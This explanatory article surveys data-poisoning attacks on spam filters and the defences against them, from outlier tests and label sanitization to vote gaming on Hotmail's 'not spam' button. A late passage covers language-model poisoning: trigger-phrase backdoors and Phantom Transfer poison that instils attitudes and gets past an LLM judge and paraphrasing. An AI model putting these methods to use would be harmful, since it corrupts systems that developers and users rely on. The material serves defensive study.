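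Two features of the experiment make the defence look better than it would in practice. The trusted set was as large as the training set, whereas a mail service could check only a tiny fraction of its mail by hand. The experiment also used only 54 words. The local density detector, which compares how crowded a message's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, did best on Spambase but worst on images of handwritten digits with 784 features. The researchers attribute the poor result on the digits to the difficulty of estimating density when there are many features, and the filters of large mail services had far more than 784.

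The detectors were also much weaker against false labels. When the attacker poisoned 20% of the training data by flipping the labels of random messages, the filter's error was 18.0% without a defence and 14.9% with one. Flipped messages are real emails, so they tend to lie closer to honest mail than messages built for maximum damage do. Paudice and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to trade damage against the risk of detection. Early rejection relies on this trade-off, since it removes the most damaging examples first and leaves the attacker with weaker ones.

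### When the detector learns from poisoned data

An operator without trusted mail has to fit the detector to the same data it is supposed to check, which can make an attack look normal. Koh and colleagues assume the operator is in this position.

The nearest-neighbour test is the easiest to evade. In a basic dictionary attack, the attacker might send 101 identical messages. Each has at least five exact copies in the data, so its distance to the fifth-nearest message is zero, and the test ranks it among the most normal messages in the collection. If the operator compares them only with trusted mail, their nearest neighbours are ordinary emails that lack almost all of their words, so the attack messages stand out.

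Averages are harder to shift. If an attacker adds 30 messages to 1,000 clean ones, the average moves only about 3% of the distance towards them, so the distance test still works fairly well. But the loss test relies on a filter that has trained on the poisoned messages and may have learned to predict their labels. An attacker who plans for these tests can get past several of them at once.

RONI is vulnerable too, since the 2008 version drew its trial messages from the existing training mail. If dictionary messages already make up 1% of that mail, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the five 20-message training sets contains one. A filter trained on such a set is already damaged before the candidate is added, so another dictionary message can do less harm, and the measured damage may fall below the threshold.

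A trusted set gives the tests a reliable reference only if the attacker cannot tamper with it. Paudice and colleagues warn that if the trusted data is contaminated, the attacker can poison the detector as well as the filter. The set also has to be kept current, because a detector fitted to last year's ham may rate a new mailing list as unusual as an attack.

Trusted mail may also need less checking. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) suggests that an operator could skip resource-intensive poisoning checks on data collected and labelled by a trusted party, and reserve them for data from the internet or outside labellers.

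### Checking the label

A false label on an ordinary message is hard to spot from the content alone, but it conflicts with the labels on similar mail. Microsoft's engineers planned to use this conflict before most research on poisoning began. Their patent *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, first filed in March 2003, describes a system in which chosen users vote on whether samples of their own mail are spam. If a user and the filter strongly disagree, the system can remove the message from the training data or send it to a person for inspection.

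The patent offers two ways of finding these disagreements. In cross-validation, the operator trains a filter on the votes of about 90% of the users and compares its output with the votes of the rest. In "test-on-training", the operator trains on every vote and then runs the filter on the same messages. A filter normally reproduces the labels it trained on, so if its output still differs from a label, that label must conflict sharply with many others.

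According to Microsoft, cross-validation finds more labelling mistakes than test-on-training, but a larger share of its flags are false alarms. Test-on-training is therefore better for removing examples automatically, and cross-validation is better for choosing which examples a person should review.

Both methods assume that most labels on similar messages are correct. If 100 copies of a spam message enter training as ham, the filter may learn to call it ham, and test-on-training will find nothing wrong. Cross-validation does better when all the false votes come from one user, because it leaves out all of that user's votes together. (The patent also uses it to find untrustworthy users.)

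The system can postpone its decision. The patent describes a quarantine filter that detects when features associated with good mail appear in unusual quantities. For example, a spammer might send a little harmless mail from one internet address until the filter treats that address as good, then switch to spam. When the volume from that address jumps, the system holds the messages until enough users have voted on similar ones. This is slower than rejecting the messages outright, but it gives a legitimate new sender a chance to be recognised.

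An operator can also correct suspicious labels instead of discarding the messages. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, do this by letting each message's neighbours vote:

1. Find the $k$ training messages most similar to the one under test.
2. Work out what share of them have the most common label.
3. If that share is at least a threshold $\eta$, give the message that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.

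With $k=10$ and $\eta=0.8$, for example, a message labelled ham is relabelled as spam if at least eight of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled spam. The main experiments used $\eta=0.5$. With only two labels, the more common one has at least half the votes, so this setting gives every message the majority label of its neighbours.

The researchers again used Spambase, with 100 messages for training and 100 trusted ones for choosing $k$. Their attacker knew the training data and the filter, and flipped whichever labels would do the most harm. Flipping 20 of the 100 labels multiplied the filter's error rate by 4.5. Relabelling brought the error rate back to about its level with clean data. With no attack, relabelling made the filter slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels.

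This result looks much better than the outlier detectors' performance against random flips, but the attacks were different. Flipping a label does the most damage when the message is clearly spam or clearly ham, but these flips are also easy to correct because the message's neighbours nearly all have the same label. Marginal messages have both spam and ham neighbours, so the vote can produce either label. The researchers left less aggressive attacks, and groups of attack messages that work together, for future work.

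The best settings also depend on whether an attack is under way, which an operator may not know. In tests on a medical dataset, larger values of $k$ worked better when the attacker had flipped many labels, and smaller values worked better when there were few or no flipped labels. A higher $\eta$ left more honest labels alone but also corrected fewer false ones.

Relabelling is riskier than rejection when the test is wrong. If an operator wrongly rejects a legitimate newsletter, the filter loses one example of ham, whereas relabelling it as spam trains the filter to treat similar newsletters as spam. Rejection or a second opinion is therefore safer when a label is merely doubtful.

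### Testing a whole batch

Examples that look harmless one at a time may do damage together, so an operator can also test the filter that results from them. Papernot derives a test of this kind from a security principle called fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses anything it has no positive reason to allow. For each new batch of training data:

1. Train a candidate filter that includes the batch, and keep the current filter in use.
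2. Run both filters on held-out mail that neither has trained on.
3. If performance has not changed too much, replace the current filter with the candidate.
4. Otherwise discard the candidate and the whole batch.

This takes much less computation than RONI, because an operator who retrains every week has to train the new filter anyway and only needs to add the comparison. But the operator loses every honest message in a rejected batch. An attacker who can spoil batch after batch may also benefit by stopping the filter from learning about new spam.

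Papernot proposed the test in a conference talk without trying it on a spam filter. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, recommends similar checks on the basis of Google's experience with attempts to poison Gmail's filter. He suggests several ways to measure how much a new filter differs from the old one:

- **Dark launch:** run the new filter on live mail without acting on its verdicts, and compare them with the current filter's.
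- **A/B test:** let the new filter handle a small fraction of the mail.
- **Backtest:** run the new filter on past mail.

A dark launch, which runs the new filter on live mail without acting on its decisions, is the safest way to try a filter on current mail because a bad filter cannot lose anybody's messages. It needs no labels, but without them it can only show that the new filter's decisions differ from the old one's, not whether they are worse. If the new filter marks far more mail as spam, the cause may be a poisoned batch or a real wave of spam that the old filter was missing.

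Bursztein's other recommendation helps to tell these apart. The operator builds a trusted "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content, and releases a new filter only if it classifies them accurately. A filter should still pass after learning to catch a new spam campaign, but should fail if it has learned to block ordinary office email.

The filter must be tested on enough ham to detect the damage. Suppose a healthy filter loses 0.1% of ham and an attack raises this to 0.5%. On 1,000 ham messages, the healthy filter would lose one on average and the poisoned filter five. If the operator rejects any filter that loses four or more, about 2% of healthy filters will fail by chance, and about a quarter of poisoned ones will pass. On 10,000 ham messages, the averages are 10 and 50, and a limit of 25 would almost always separate healthy filters from poisoned ones. A test on 100 ham messages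 would be enough to detect a dictionary attack that makes the filter lose a third of its ham.

A focused attack could still pass because, as with RONI, the test does not include the target. An operator can narrow this gap by adding examples of mail that must not go missing, such as bids, invoices and messages from banks, but this protects only the kinds of mail the operator thought of in advance.

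Papernot expects batch testing to make attacks harder by forcing attackers to introduce changes gradually. But gradual changes can add up if the operator compares each new filter only with the last one. A rule that lets each filter lose 0.1 percentage points more ham than its predecessor would allow an increase of a full percentage point after ten batches, ten times the healthy filter's original rate. A fixed limit on ham loss, measured on the golden dataset, would stop the decline much sooner, provided the dataset contains the kind of mail under attack.

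## What can an attacker still do once the blatant examples are gone?

In principle, once blatant examples are rejected early, an attacker can only shift the training data a little at a time or mislabel marginal examples. A filter with a single feature shows why this seems reasonable.

Suppose the filter gives each message one score. Ham averages 2 and spam averages 8, so the filter puts its threshold halfway between them, at 5, and marks anything higher as spam. It has trained on 1,000 ham messages. An attacker then gets 30 more messages into training as ham, each with a score of 1,000. The ham average rises to

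$$\frac{1000\times 2+30\times 1000}{1030}\approx 31.1$$

and the threshold rises to about 19.5, halfway between 31.1 and 8. Nearly all spam now scores below the threshold, so the filter delivers it.

Now suppose the operator refuses any "ham" message that scores more than 3 away from the ham average. The attacker's messages can then score at most 5. Thirty messages with that score raise the ham average to 2.09 and the threshold to 5.04, so the filter barely changes. A message that scores 5 is also as close to average spam as to average ham, so the attacker's most damaging remaining example is a marginal one.

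The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let $n$ clean examples have the average $\mu$, and let the attacker add $\varepsilon n$ examples $x_i$, each at most a distance $r$ from $\mu$. The new average $\mu'$ differs from the old one by the sum of the attacker's deviations divided by the total number of examples:

$$\lVert\mu'-\mu\rVert=\frac{\big\lVert\sum_i (x_i-\mu)\big\rVert}{n+\varepsilon n}\le\frac{\varepsilon n\,r}{n(1+\varepsilon)}=\frac{\varepsilon r}{1+\varepsilon}$$

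With $\varepsilon=0.03$ and $r=3$, the ham average can move by at most 0.087, and the threshold by half of that. The limit holds for any number of features. But even a small shift can cause many errors if a lot of mail lies close to the threshold.

### Why some mail is easier to poison

The damage depends on how widely the scores of honest mail are spread. Suppose ham and spam scores each follow a bell curve, and the operator chooses $r$ so that the test accepts 99.7% of honest ham. The attacker again adds 3% poison at the edge of the accepted range.

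| | Tightly grouped mail | Widely spread mail |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores | 1 | 3 |
| Allowed distance $r$ | 3 | 9 |
| Threshold after the attack | 5.04 | 5.13 |
| Spam delivered before the attack | 0.135% | 15.9% |
| Spam delivered after the attack | 0.156% | 16.9% |

The attack does about 50 times as much damage to the widely spread mail. The operator has to accept more unusual messages to avoid losing legitimate ones, which gives the attacker more room. More spam also sits just above the threshold, so the same movement lets more of it through.

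*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for linear filters, which add up weighted features. Such a filter can resist poisoning without any defence if the two classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker can choose from only a small range of examples.

They compared this theory with the results of four leading attacks on standard datasets. Each attack added 3% poison, and no defence was used. The error rate rose by less than 4 percentage points on images of handwritten digits, such as 1s and 7s, by about 9 points on dog and fish photographs, and by more than 30 points on the Enron spam dataset. The four attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, which suggests the data mattered more than the choice of attack.

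A filter with a low error rate before an attack can still be vulnerable. Suya and colleagues made a cleaner version of the Enron collection by removing the 3% of messages closest to the filter's dividing line. Poisoning still raised the error rate by more than 30 percentage points, so removing marginal messages from unpoisoned mail is not enough to make a filter safe.

Email is a difficult case partly because it has so many features. Suppose 1,000 words have nothing to do with spam, and each appears once in a random half of all messages. These words alone put a typical ham message about $\sqrt{1000\times 0.25}\approx 16$ away from the ham average. A distance test has to allow at least that much, even if the ham and spam averages are only 6 apart. An attacker can use all of that distance on the few words that do matter, so 3% poison could move the ham average by 0.47 instead of 0.087. The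 slab test reduces this problem because it ignores the irrelevant words.

### Coordinated messages

In the experiments by Paudice and colleagues, anomaly detectors stopped an attacker who didn't try to avoid them. Koh and colleagues tested an attacker who planned for the detectors. They trained a linear filter on 4,137 Enron messages, and it misclassified about 3% of the test mail. The attacker could add poisoned messages equal to 3% of the training set, or about 124 messages. The operator used one of the five anomaly tests (distance, slab, loss, subspace or nearest-neighbour) to discard the strangest 5% of each class.

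These tests defeated every earlier attack the researchers tried. They then designed three new attacks, and the strongest raised the filter's error rate from 3% to about 24%, whichever of the five tests the operator chose. The other two raised it to about 18% and 23%. When the task was to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%. In the 2018 version of the study by Koh and colleagues, even 1% poison, or about 41 messages, raised the error rate on Enron from 3% to 13%.

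The attack succeeded because the operator had no trusted mail, so the tests compared the attacker's messages partly with one another. A tight group of attack messages passes the nearest-neighbour test, just as identical dictionary messages do. Grouping also weakens two other tests:

- **Subspace:** if enough messages share an odd combination of words, that combination becomes one of the main ways in which the mail varies, and the test stops treating it as odd.
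- **Loss:** the filter reduces its training errors more by fitting a group of similar messages than by fitting a single stray one. It therefore learns the group's labels, and the messages no longer seem mislabelled.

The distance and slab tests keep working, but the attacker can choose messages that stay within their limits.

Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common kinds of linear filter, an attacker can achieve any result possible with varied messages by using copies of just two, one labelled ham and one labelled spam. Removing exact duplicates gives little protection, because near-copies have the same effect.

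Some of the tests still helped. Without the distance test, an attacker could have changed the filter almost without limit. The slab and loss tests each lowered the error rate on Enron by a few percentage points, while the nearest-neighbour and subspace tests added nothing. Suya and colleagues' undefended filter lost more than 30 points on the same collection, compared with about 21 for the defended filter here. The experiments differ in their details, but the comparison suggests that the tests prevented less than half of the damage.

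A trusted set of mail might not have helped much either. The attacks were designed around distance and slab limits calculated from clean mail, so they would probably have passed those two tests even if no poison had reached the detector. Trusted mail should help more with the nearest-neighbour and subspace tests.

The attacker in the experiment had the advantage of knowing the training mail, the test mail and how the operator trained the filter. When the attacker did not know the test mail, the three attacks reached error rates of 11%, 17% and 19%, still several times the original 3%. The loss test became much more effective when the attacker was wrong about the training method, for example when the operator trained on each message only once. Keeping these details private therefore gives an operator some protection, although a determined attacker may work them out.

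Koh and colleagues also designed the attacks to pass all five tests, but ran the tests one at a time, so they did not measure what would happen if an operator used them together. No one read the messages either. Each was a list of word counts, and the words might not form a sentence, so a person could have noticed a problem that the automatic tests missed.

With the distance test in place, stronger regularisation, a common precaution, generally led to more errors. Regularisation keeps a filter's weights small, which limits how much any single example can affect it, so it would seem to protect against poisoning. But it also made the filter less able to fit both the poison and the honest mail, so the filter did worse on the honest mail.

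Koh and colleagues let an attacker copy real messages from the test set, reverse their labels and add them to the training data. This did much less harm than attacks that also controlled the content. The result supports part of the case for early rejection, since mislabelling ordinary mail is a weak attack once the tests are in place. But the coordinated attacks fit neither of the two options that early rejection is supposed to leave an attacker, because they took effect in a single round of training and did not depend on honest disagreement about a label.

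### What an operator can guarantee

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against the next one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore looked for a limit on the damage that any attack could do. Their method applies to an operator who removes outliers and then trains a filter by minimising its total loss, a measure of how badly it fits the examples. The limit is

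$$\min_{\theta}\Big[\frac{1}{n}L(\theta;D)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the clean mail, $L(\theta;D)$ is the total loss of a filter with weights $\theta$ on that mail, $\ell$ is its loss on one message, and $F$ is the set of all messages that would pass the outlier tests. The argument goes as follows:

1. Pick any filter $\theta$ and measure its average loss on the clean mail.
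2. Find the message in $F$ that this filter fits worst. No set of attack messages can add more loss than copies of that one.
3. Add the two losses, multiplying the second by $\varepsilon$.
4. Training finds the filter with the lowest total loss, so the operator's filter cannot have a higher total than $\theta$ does. Its loss on the clean mail alone is no higher than its total.
5. This is true of every $\theta$, so the operator can use whichever gives the lowest limit.

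For example, suppose some filter has an average loss of 0.05 on clean mail and a loss of at most 1 on any message that passes the tests. With 3% poison, the limit is $0.05+0.03\times 1=0.08$. A support vector machine has a loss of at least 1 on every message it misclassifies, so its error rate on the clean mail cannot exceed 8%. If a message with a loss of 10 could pass the tests, the limit would be 0.35, which is too high to be reassuring.

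The guarantee assumes that there is enough data for the filter to do about as well on new mail as on its training mail, and that removing outliers does not discard honest messages the filter needs. The calculation also requires clean data, which an operator under attack may not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore offer the calculation as a way to compare defences during design, and do not claim that it protects a filter in use.

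The first experiment used an ideal operator who knows the true average of each class and applies both the distance and slab tests. On the digits, no attack that added 30% poison could raise the error rate above 7%, and on the dog and fish photographs the limit was 10%. The strongest attacks found reached only 4%.

Text was much harder to protect. On the film reviews, 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, even though the operator knew the true averages. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the collection's 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to the task, which let a wider range of examples pass the tests without moving the two classes further apart. The Enron emails were also easier to attack than the images. The guaranteed limit on damage for Enron was far above the damage from the best attack they found, so the true risk could lie anywhere between these two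 figures.

In a more realistic test, the operator had to estimate the averages from the poisoned data. With up to 5% poison, the image datasets were still safe. With 30%, the error rate rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the photographs. That much poison moves the averages, which changes the direction in which the slab test measures and allows later messages to lie well outside the original limits. A trusted reference matters most when the attacker controls a large share of the data, but email is vulnerable even with one when the attacker controls 3%.

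### Shifting the average over many rounds

An operator who keeps retraining a filter may also keep changing what it treats as normal mail, and an attacker can exploit this. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied this weakness in detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like. An attacker who can influence that traffic can train the detector to accept a later attack.

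Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast this can happen. Their detector accepts an example if it lies within a distance $r$ of the average, then includes it in the average. The attacker does best by placing each example at the edge of the accepted range, toward the final target. Each example moves the average slightly, so the next one can lie a little further out.

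The outcome depends on whether the detector forgets old data. If it keeps everything, each new example counts for less than the one before. After $i$ attack examples, a detector that started with $n$ honest ones has moved by at most

$$D_i\le\ln\Big(1+\frac{i}{n}\Big)$$

where $D_i$ is measured in multiples of $r$. If the detector keeps only a fixed number $n$ of examples and drops an old one whenever a new one arrives, the movement is $D_i=i/n$, which grows without limit. Kloft and Laskov considered several rules for choosing which example to drop, and the growth was linear under all of them. For a detector that starts with 1,000 examples and then receives only the attacker's, the difference is large:

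| Distance moved | Attack examples needed if the detector keeps everything | Attack examples needed with a window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1r$ | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| $3r$ | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| $5r$ | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Keeping all old mail would slow the attacker, but it would also slow the filter's response to new spam, so a spam filter will probably need to train on only a limited window of recent mail.

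Fortunately, an attacker rarely supplies all the new mail. Suppose a fraction $\nu$ of new examples come from the attacker, and the honest ones keep their original average. Each attack example pushes the detector's average outwards by $r/n$. Each honest example pulls it back by $D r/n$ on average, where $D$ is how far it has already moved. The movement stops when the two balance:

$$\nu=(1-\nu)D\quad\Rightarrow\quad D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

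An attacker who supplies 5% of the examples can therefore move the average by only about $0.053r$, however long the attack lasts. The earlier limit, for a single round with a trusted average, is $\nu r$, or $0.05r$, so this attacker gains almost nothing by continuing for more rounds. If the attacker supplies 50% of the examples, the limits are $0.5r$ for one round and $r$ for many.

In the one-feature example, the detector accepts ham that scores up to 5. To get an average spam message with a score of 8 accepted, an attacker would have to move the ham average by a full $r$, which requires supplying half of all new "ham". Getting a borderline spam message with a score of 5.5 accepted requires supplying only about 14%.

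The limit holds only while the detector keeps accepting honest mail. As the average moves, honest messages on the side it moves away from fall outside the accepted range. This raises the attacker's share of accepted mail, so the average moves faster. If ham scores have a standard deviation of 1, moving the average by $0.5r$ would make the detector reject about 7% of honest ham.

An operator can use this side effect as an alarm. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back until there is enough to estimate how much honest data the detector would refuse. If the figure exceeds a set limit $\alpha$, the operator stops the updates and restores a safe version. The average can then move by at most

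$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

multiples of $r$. With $\nu=5\%$ and $\alpha=0.5\%$, that is 0.058, only slightly more than the 0.053 for a detector that never refuses honest data.

Kloft and Laskov checked the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. An attacker who controlled all new data had to replace at most 35% of the training examples to get an attack accepted. An attacker who controlled only part of the new data needed between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic, depending on the attack (they give the range as 5 to 20% in their text). The theory predicted that the attacker would need 15.2% for one attack, and in simulations that attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

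These shares are small because the attacks already looked much like normal requests, lying only $0.06r$ to $0.18r$ outside the accepted range. The detector was also much simpler than a spam filter, so the percentages do not carry over directly. Most important for an operator, the attacker's share of new data decides whether the movement stops. An anomaly test cannot control that share by itself, so the operator needs another limit, such as a cap on each label source's contribution.

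### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

The security company Kaspersky tried poisoning one of its own models, as described in Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*. The model, DeepQuarantine, is a neural network that examines email headers and holds back suspicious messages until Kaspersky has had time to update its spam rules. It trains on headers from customers who have agreed to share them, and the company's main spam filter labels each message.

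The imaginary attacker wanted DeepQuarantine to hold back all mail from a rival company, a focused attack of the kind Nelson and colleagues had described. The attack messages were obvious spam with headers resembling the rival's, so the main filter correctly labelled them as spam. Kaspersky tested shares of poison from 0.1% to 10%.

The straightforward version needed about 5% of the training set, or 5 million messages in a set of 100 million. Kaspersky thought its monitoring would probably detect that many. A second version included a hidden marker, a detail that would also appear in the rival's real mail on the day of the model's release. This version needed only 0.1%, or 100,000 messages.

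Neither showed up in the usual measures of quality, since precision and recall (the share of spam that the model catches) hardly changed at any level of poisoning. One reason may be that Kaspersky put the same share of attack messages into the test data, still labelled as spam. A model that had learned to associate the rival's headers with spam would classify those messages correctly.

Kaspersky then looked for a test that would notice. Standard statistical comparisons of the old and new models were no help. On large samples they reported significant differences even between two clean models, and small samples often contained none of the rival's mail. The company had more success with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of scores would have to move to match another:

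$$W=\int \lvert F_{\text{old}}(t)-F_{\text{new}}(t)\rvert\,dt$$

$F_{\text{old}}(t)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(t)$ are the shares of legitimate mail that the old and new models score at or below $t$. Suppose the rival sends 0.1% of all legitimate mail, and poisoning raises the score of each of its messages from 0.1 to 0.9. The distance between the two distributions is then $0.001\times 0.8=0.0008$. To tell whether such a small change is suspicious, Kaspersky measured how much clean models from different periods normally differ. The test flagged no clean models and detected both versions of the attack.

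It could not detect a third version, whose marker would not appear in real mail until a year later. Until then, the poisoned model treats the rival's mail normally, so a comparison finds no difference. Kaspersky concluded that dark launches and A/B tests would not help either, and recommended searching the training data for possible markers. A delayed attack therefore gets past the batch tests that Papernot and Bursztein recommend, without causing any gradual change that the tests could detect.

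### Does the share of poison matter, or the number of examples?

Kaspersky's marker cut the amount of poison needed to a fiftieth. The scoring formula in SpamBayes shows how this can happen. In the earlier example of a colleague's surname, 101 attack messages raised the score from 0.09 to 0.83 in a mailbox of 10,000 messages. In a mailbox ten times as large, with the surname equally common, the same 101 messages would raise it only to 0.38. The extra honest mail counteracts the attack, so the effect depends on the attacker's share of the mail.

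If a word never appears in honest mail, its score depends only on the number of attack messages that contain it, because no honest message provides evidence against it. After ten spam messages it scores 0.95, whether the mailbox holds a thousand messages or a million.

The Lethal Dose Conjecture, which Suya and colleagues discuss, is a proposed rule for attacks on a single target. Under this rule, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to $N/n$, where $n$ is the number of clean examples the most efficient possible learner would need to classify the target correctly. Twice as much data should then tolerate twice as much poison, so an attack's success on a given target should depend on the poisoned share of the training data. Targets that are hard to learn have a large $n$ and should be easier to attack. Suya and colleagues caution that $n$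 is usually unknown and that the rule may overstate the power of an attacker who can only add examples.

Research on large language models is divided on whether an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. Anthropic found that the number matters more, and that about 250 poisoned examples can make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contains a rare trigger phrase. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, found that the share matters more for a different kind of attack, which aims to give a model a favourable attitude towards something, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, a share of 40% in both cases.

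A reader commenting on their post suggested an explanation that also fits the SpamBayes arithmetic. Clean examples rarely contain the trigger phrase, so they do little to weaken what the model has learned about it. But they do affect the model's general attitude, because every ordinary answer is some evidence of how it should behave. If this is right, a large volume of legitimate mail protects a filter well against broad attacks but poorly against attacks that rely on a rare marker.

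Draganov and colleagues' poison also survived very strong filtering. They made it by asking one model, instructed to love the chosen subject, to answer ordinary prompts, and then removing every answer that mentioned the subject. Other models that trained on the remaining answers still picked up the attitude, including models from different developers. The researchers then tried two defences:

- **An informed judge:** they told another language model, GPT-5-mini, exactly how the attack worked and what its subject was. It checked every example three times, and they removed any example that it flagged even once.
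- **Paraphrasing:** GPT-5-mini rewrote every answer in different words with the same meaning.

Neither defence stopped the attack. The judge had more information than a real operator would, since operators do not normally know what an attacker is trying to achieve. The method also made a model favour Catholicism more when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, and the defences had little effect on that either. The reverse combination did not work, so the method is not completely reliable.

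These experiments used far larger shares of poison than the 1% to 5% in most spam studies, and they shifted a model's attitude rather than making a filter misclassify mail. Even so, the results challenge the assumption that more harmful examples are easier to spot. Paudice and colleagues had concluded that an attacker must trade damage against the risk of detection. Draganov and colleagues also produced poison by a second method, directly altering the first model's internal activity. Some of those examples referred to the subject very openly, yet they were significantly less effective than the ones the judge could not find. The researchers say they still do not know what in the data carries the effect.

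## How does dividing the power to label limit an attacker?

An attacker who gets past the tests on individual messages still has to get enough messages into the training data, often under a false label. An operator can make that harder by limiting who may label mail. The idea comes from a list of security principles that the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. Papernot, who applied the list to machine learning, restates their principle of separation of privilege as the rule that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one. A safe-deposit box, for example, needs both the bank's key and the customer's, so robbing either of them is not enough to open it.

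Requiring two label sources to agree limits an attacker only if the attacker has to capture each one separately. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of capturing any one source. If the two sources are independent, the chance of capturing both is 0.25%. If the second source copies the first, the chance stays at 5%, because capturing the first controls both.

For a spam filter, the principle suggests these rules:

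| Power over labels | Rule |
|---|---|
| Proposing a label | Anyone may do it, but a proposal alone does not put a message into the training data |
| Confirming a label | A source that the proposer does not control has to agree |
| Labelling mail as ham | Only the most trustworthy sources may do it, because a false "ham" label helps to deliver spam |
| Supplying many labels | Each source's labels count only up to a limit |

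Ham labels need extra protection partly because honest users supply few of them through report buttons. A sample of reports from a large email provider contained about 1.5 million "this is spam" reports a day but only 30,000 "this is not spam" reports (Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor, 2009, *Trusting Spam Reporters*). An attacker therefore needs far fewer false reports to dominate the "not spam" reports than the "spam" reports.

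### Attacks on the "not spam" button

In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen, accusing him of training Hotmail's filter to accept his spam. In *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, Scarrow (2010), Microsoft's head of safety services, alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again*, Microsoft also alleged in the suit that they had worked with DeCaptcher.com, a service that sold solutions to the puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups.

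A post on a Microsoft blog explained how such a scheme works:

1. The spammer opens a large number of accounts.
2. The spammer sends spam to them, and the filter puts it in their junk folders.
3. Hired workers open the junk folders and click "Not Spam".
4. Once the filter has learned to accept the message, the spammer sends it to everybody else.

The blogger thought that few spammers would put in so much manual work.

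The complaint also describes a second approval step that failed to stop the spam. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* reports that the defendants allegedly moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. An associate of Mizhen then contacted Microsoft and cited the resulting statistics as evidence that people wanted the mail, and Microsoft believed this and unblocked the messages. A member of staff had to agree before the mail got through, but the evidence for that decision came from the accounts that had cast the false votes. A poll of recipients outside Mizhen's control would have provided an independent check.

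These are one side's allegations, and Mizhen did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) reports that a 2003 suit between Microsoft and Mizhen ended with him agreeing to pay $2 million and stop sending spam to Hotmail users.

Spammers soon automated the manual work. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, describe "vote gaming", in which automated programs take over real people's webmail accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The false votes let the spammer's computers keep sending for longer before the filter blocks them. Stolen accounts also defeat some precautions. For example, Hotmail's rule that panel members must have held their accounts for at least six months does not exclude a stolen account that its owner opened years ago.

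Ramachandran and colleagues examined four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Existing methods could not find the compromised accounts, so the researchers built one that looks for clusters of accounts. It identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%. They describe it as nearly ten times as effective as the clustering methods that providers used to find accounts sending spam. If the false positive rate is the share of honest accounts wrongly flagged, a service with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 170,000. Ignoring those users' votes would do them little harm, but closing their accounts would do a lot.

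Gmail has faced the same kind of attack. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead its filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

False votes can also hurt innocent senders. Bursztein calls this "feedback weaponization" and gives an example from outside email. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews to lower the rating of CNN's app. He advises operators never to let complaints trigger a penalty directly, but to check first whether the complaints are authentic and look for other evidence. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from false votes is behind them, because attackers sometimes boost innocent people's content to hide their own activity or to get those people punished.

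Requiring two complaints does not solve the problem. In 2009 a member of a mailing list for network operators suggested that mail services wait for at least two complaints about a source before treating its mail as spam. Ramasubramanian (2009), in *Yahoo and their mail filters*, replied that "horizontally scaling" spammers would game this rule, presumably by spreading their mail over so many sources that few drew a second complaint. A two-vote rule is just as weak against false "not spam" votes, because someone with a million accounts can easily cast the second vote.

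### Polling users

When an operator relies on report buttons, the most active voters have the most influence over what the filter learns. Suppose a service has a million accounts and an attacker holds 1% of them. Each month, every honest user votes once and each of the attacker's accounts votes 100 times. The attacker casts $10{,}000\times 100=1{,}000{,}000$ votes and everyone else casts 990,000, so the attacker supplies about 50% of the labels.

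If the operator instead asks every account for one vote, the attacker supplies 1%. In practice many honest users ignore such requests, while the attacker answers every one. If only one honest user in five replies, the attacker's share is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times 0.2}\approx 4.8\%$$

An operator who wants to keep the report button can give less weight to each account's later votes. For instance, an account's first vote might count fully, its second as half a vote, its third as a third, and so on. A hundred votes from one account would then count as about 5.2 full votes. Bursztein recommends either reducing the weight of later votes or limiting how many examples each user can contribute.

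| How the operator counts votes | Attacker's share |
|---|---|
| Every volunteered vote counts fully | 50% |
| An account's $n$th volunteered vote counts $1/n$ | 5% |
| Every account gets one request, and one honest user in five replies | 5% |
| Every account gets one request, and everybody replies | 1% |

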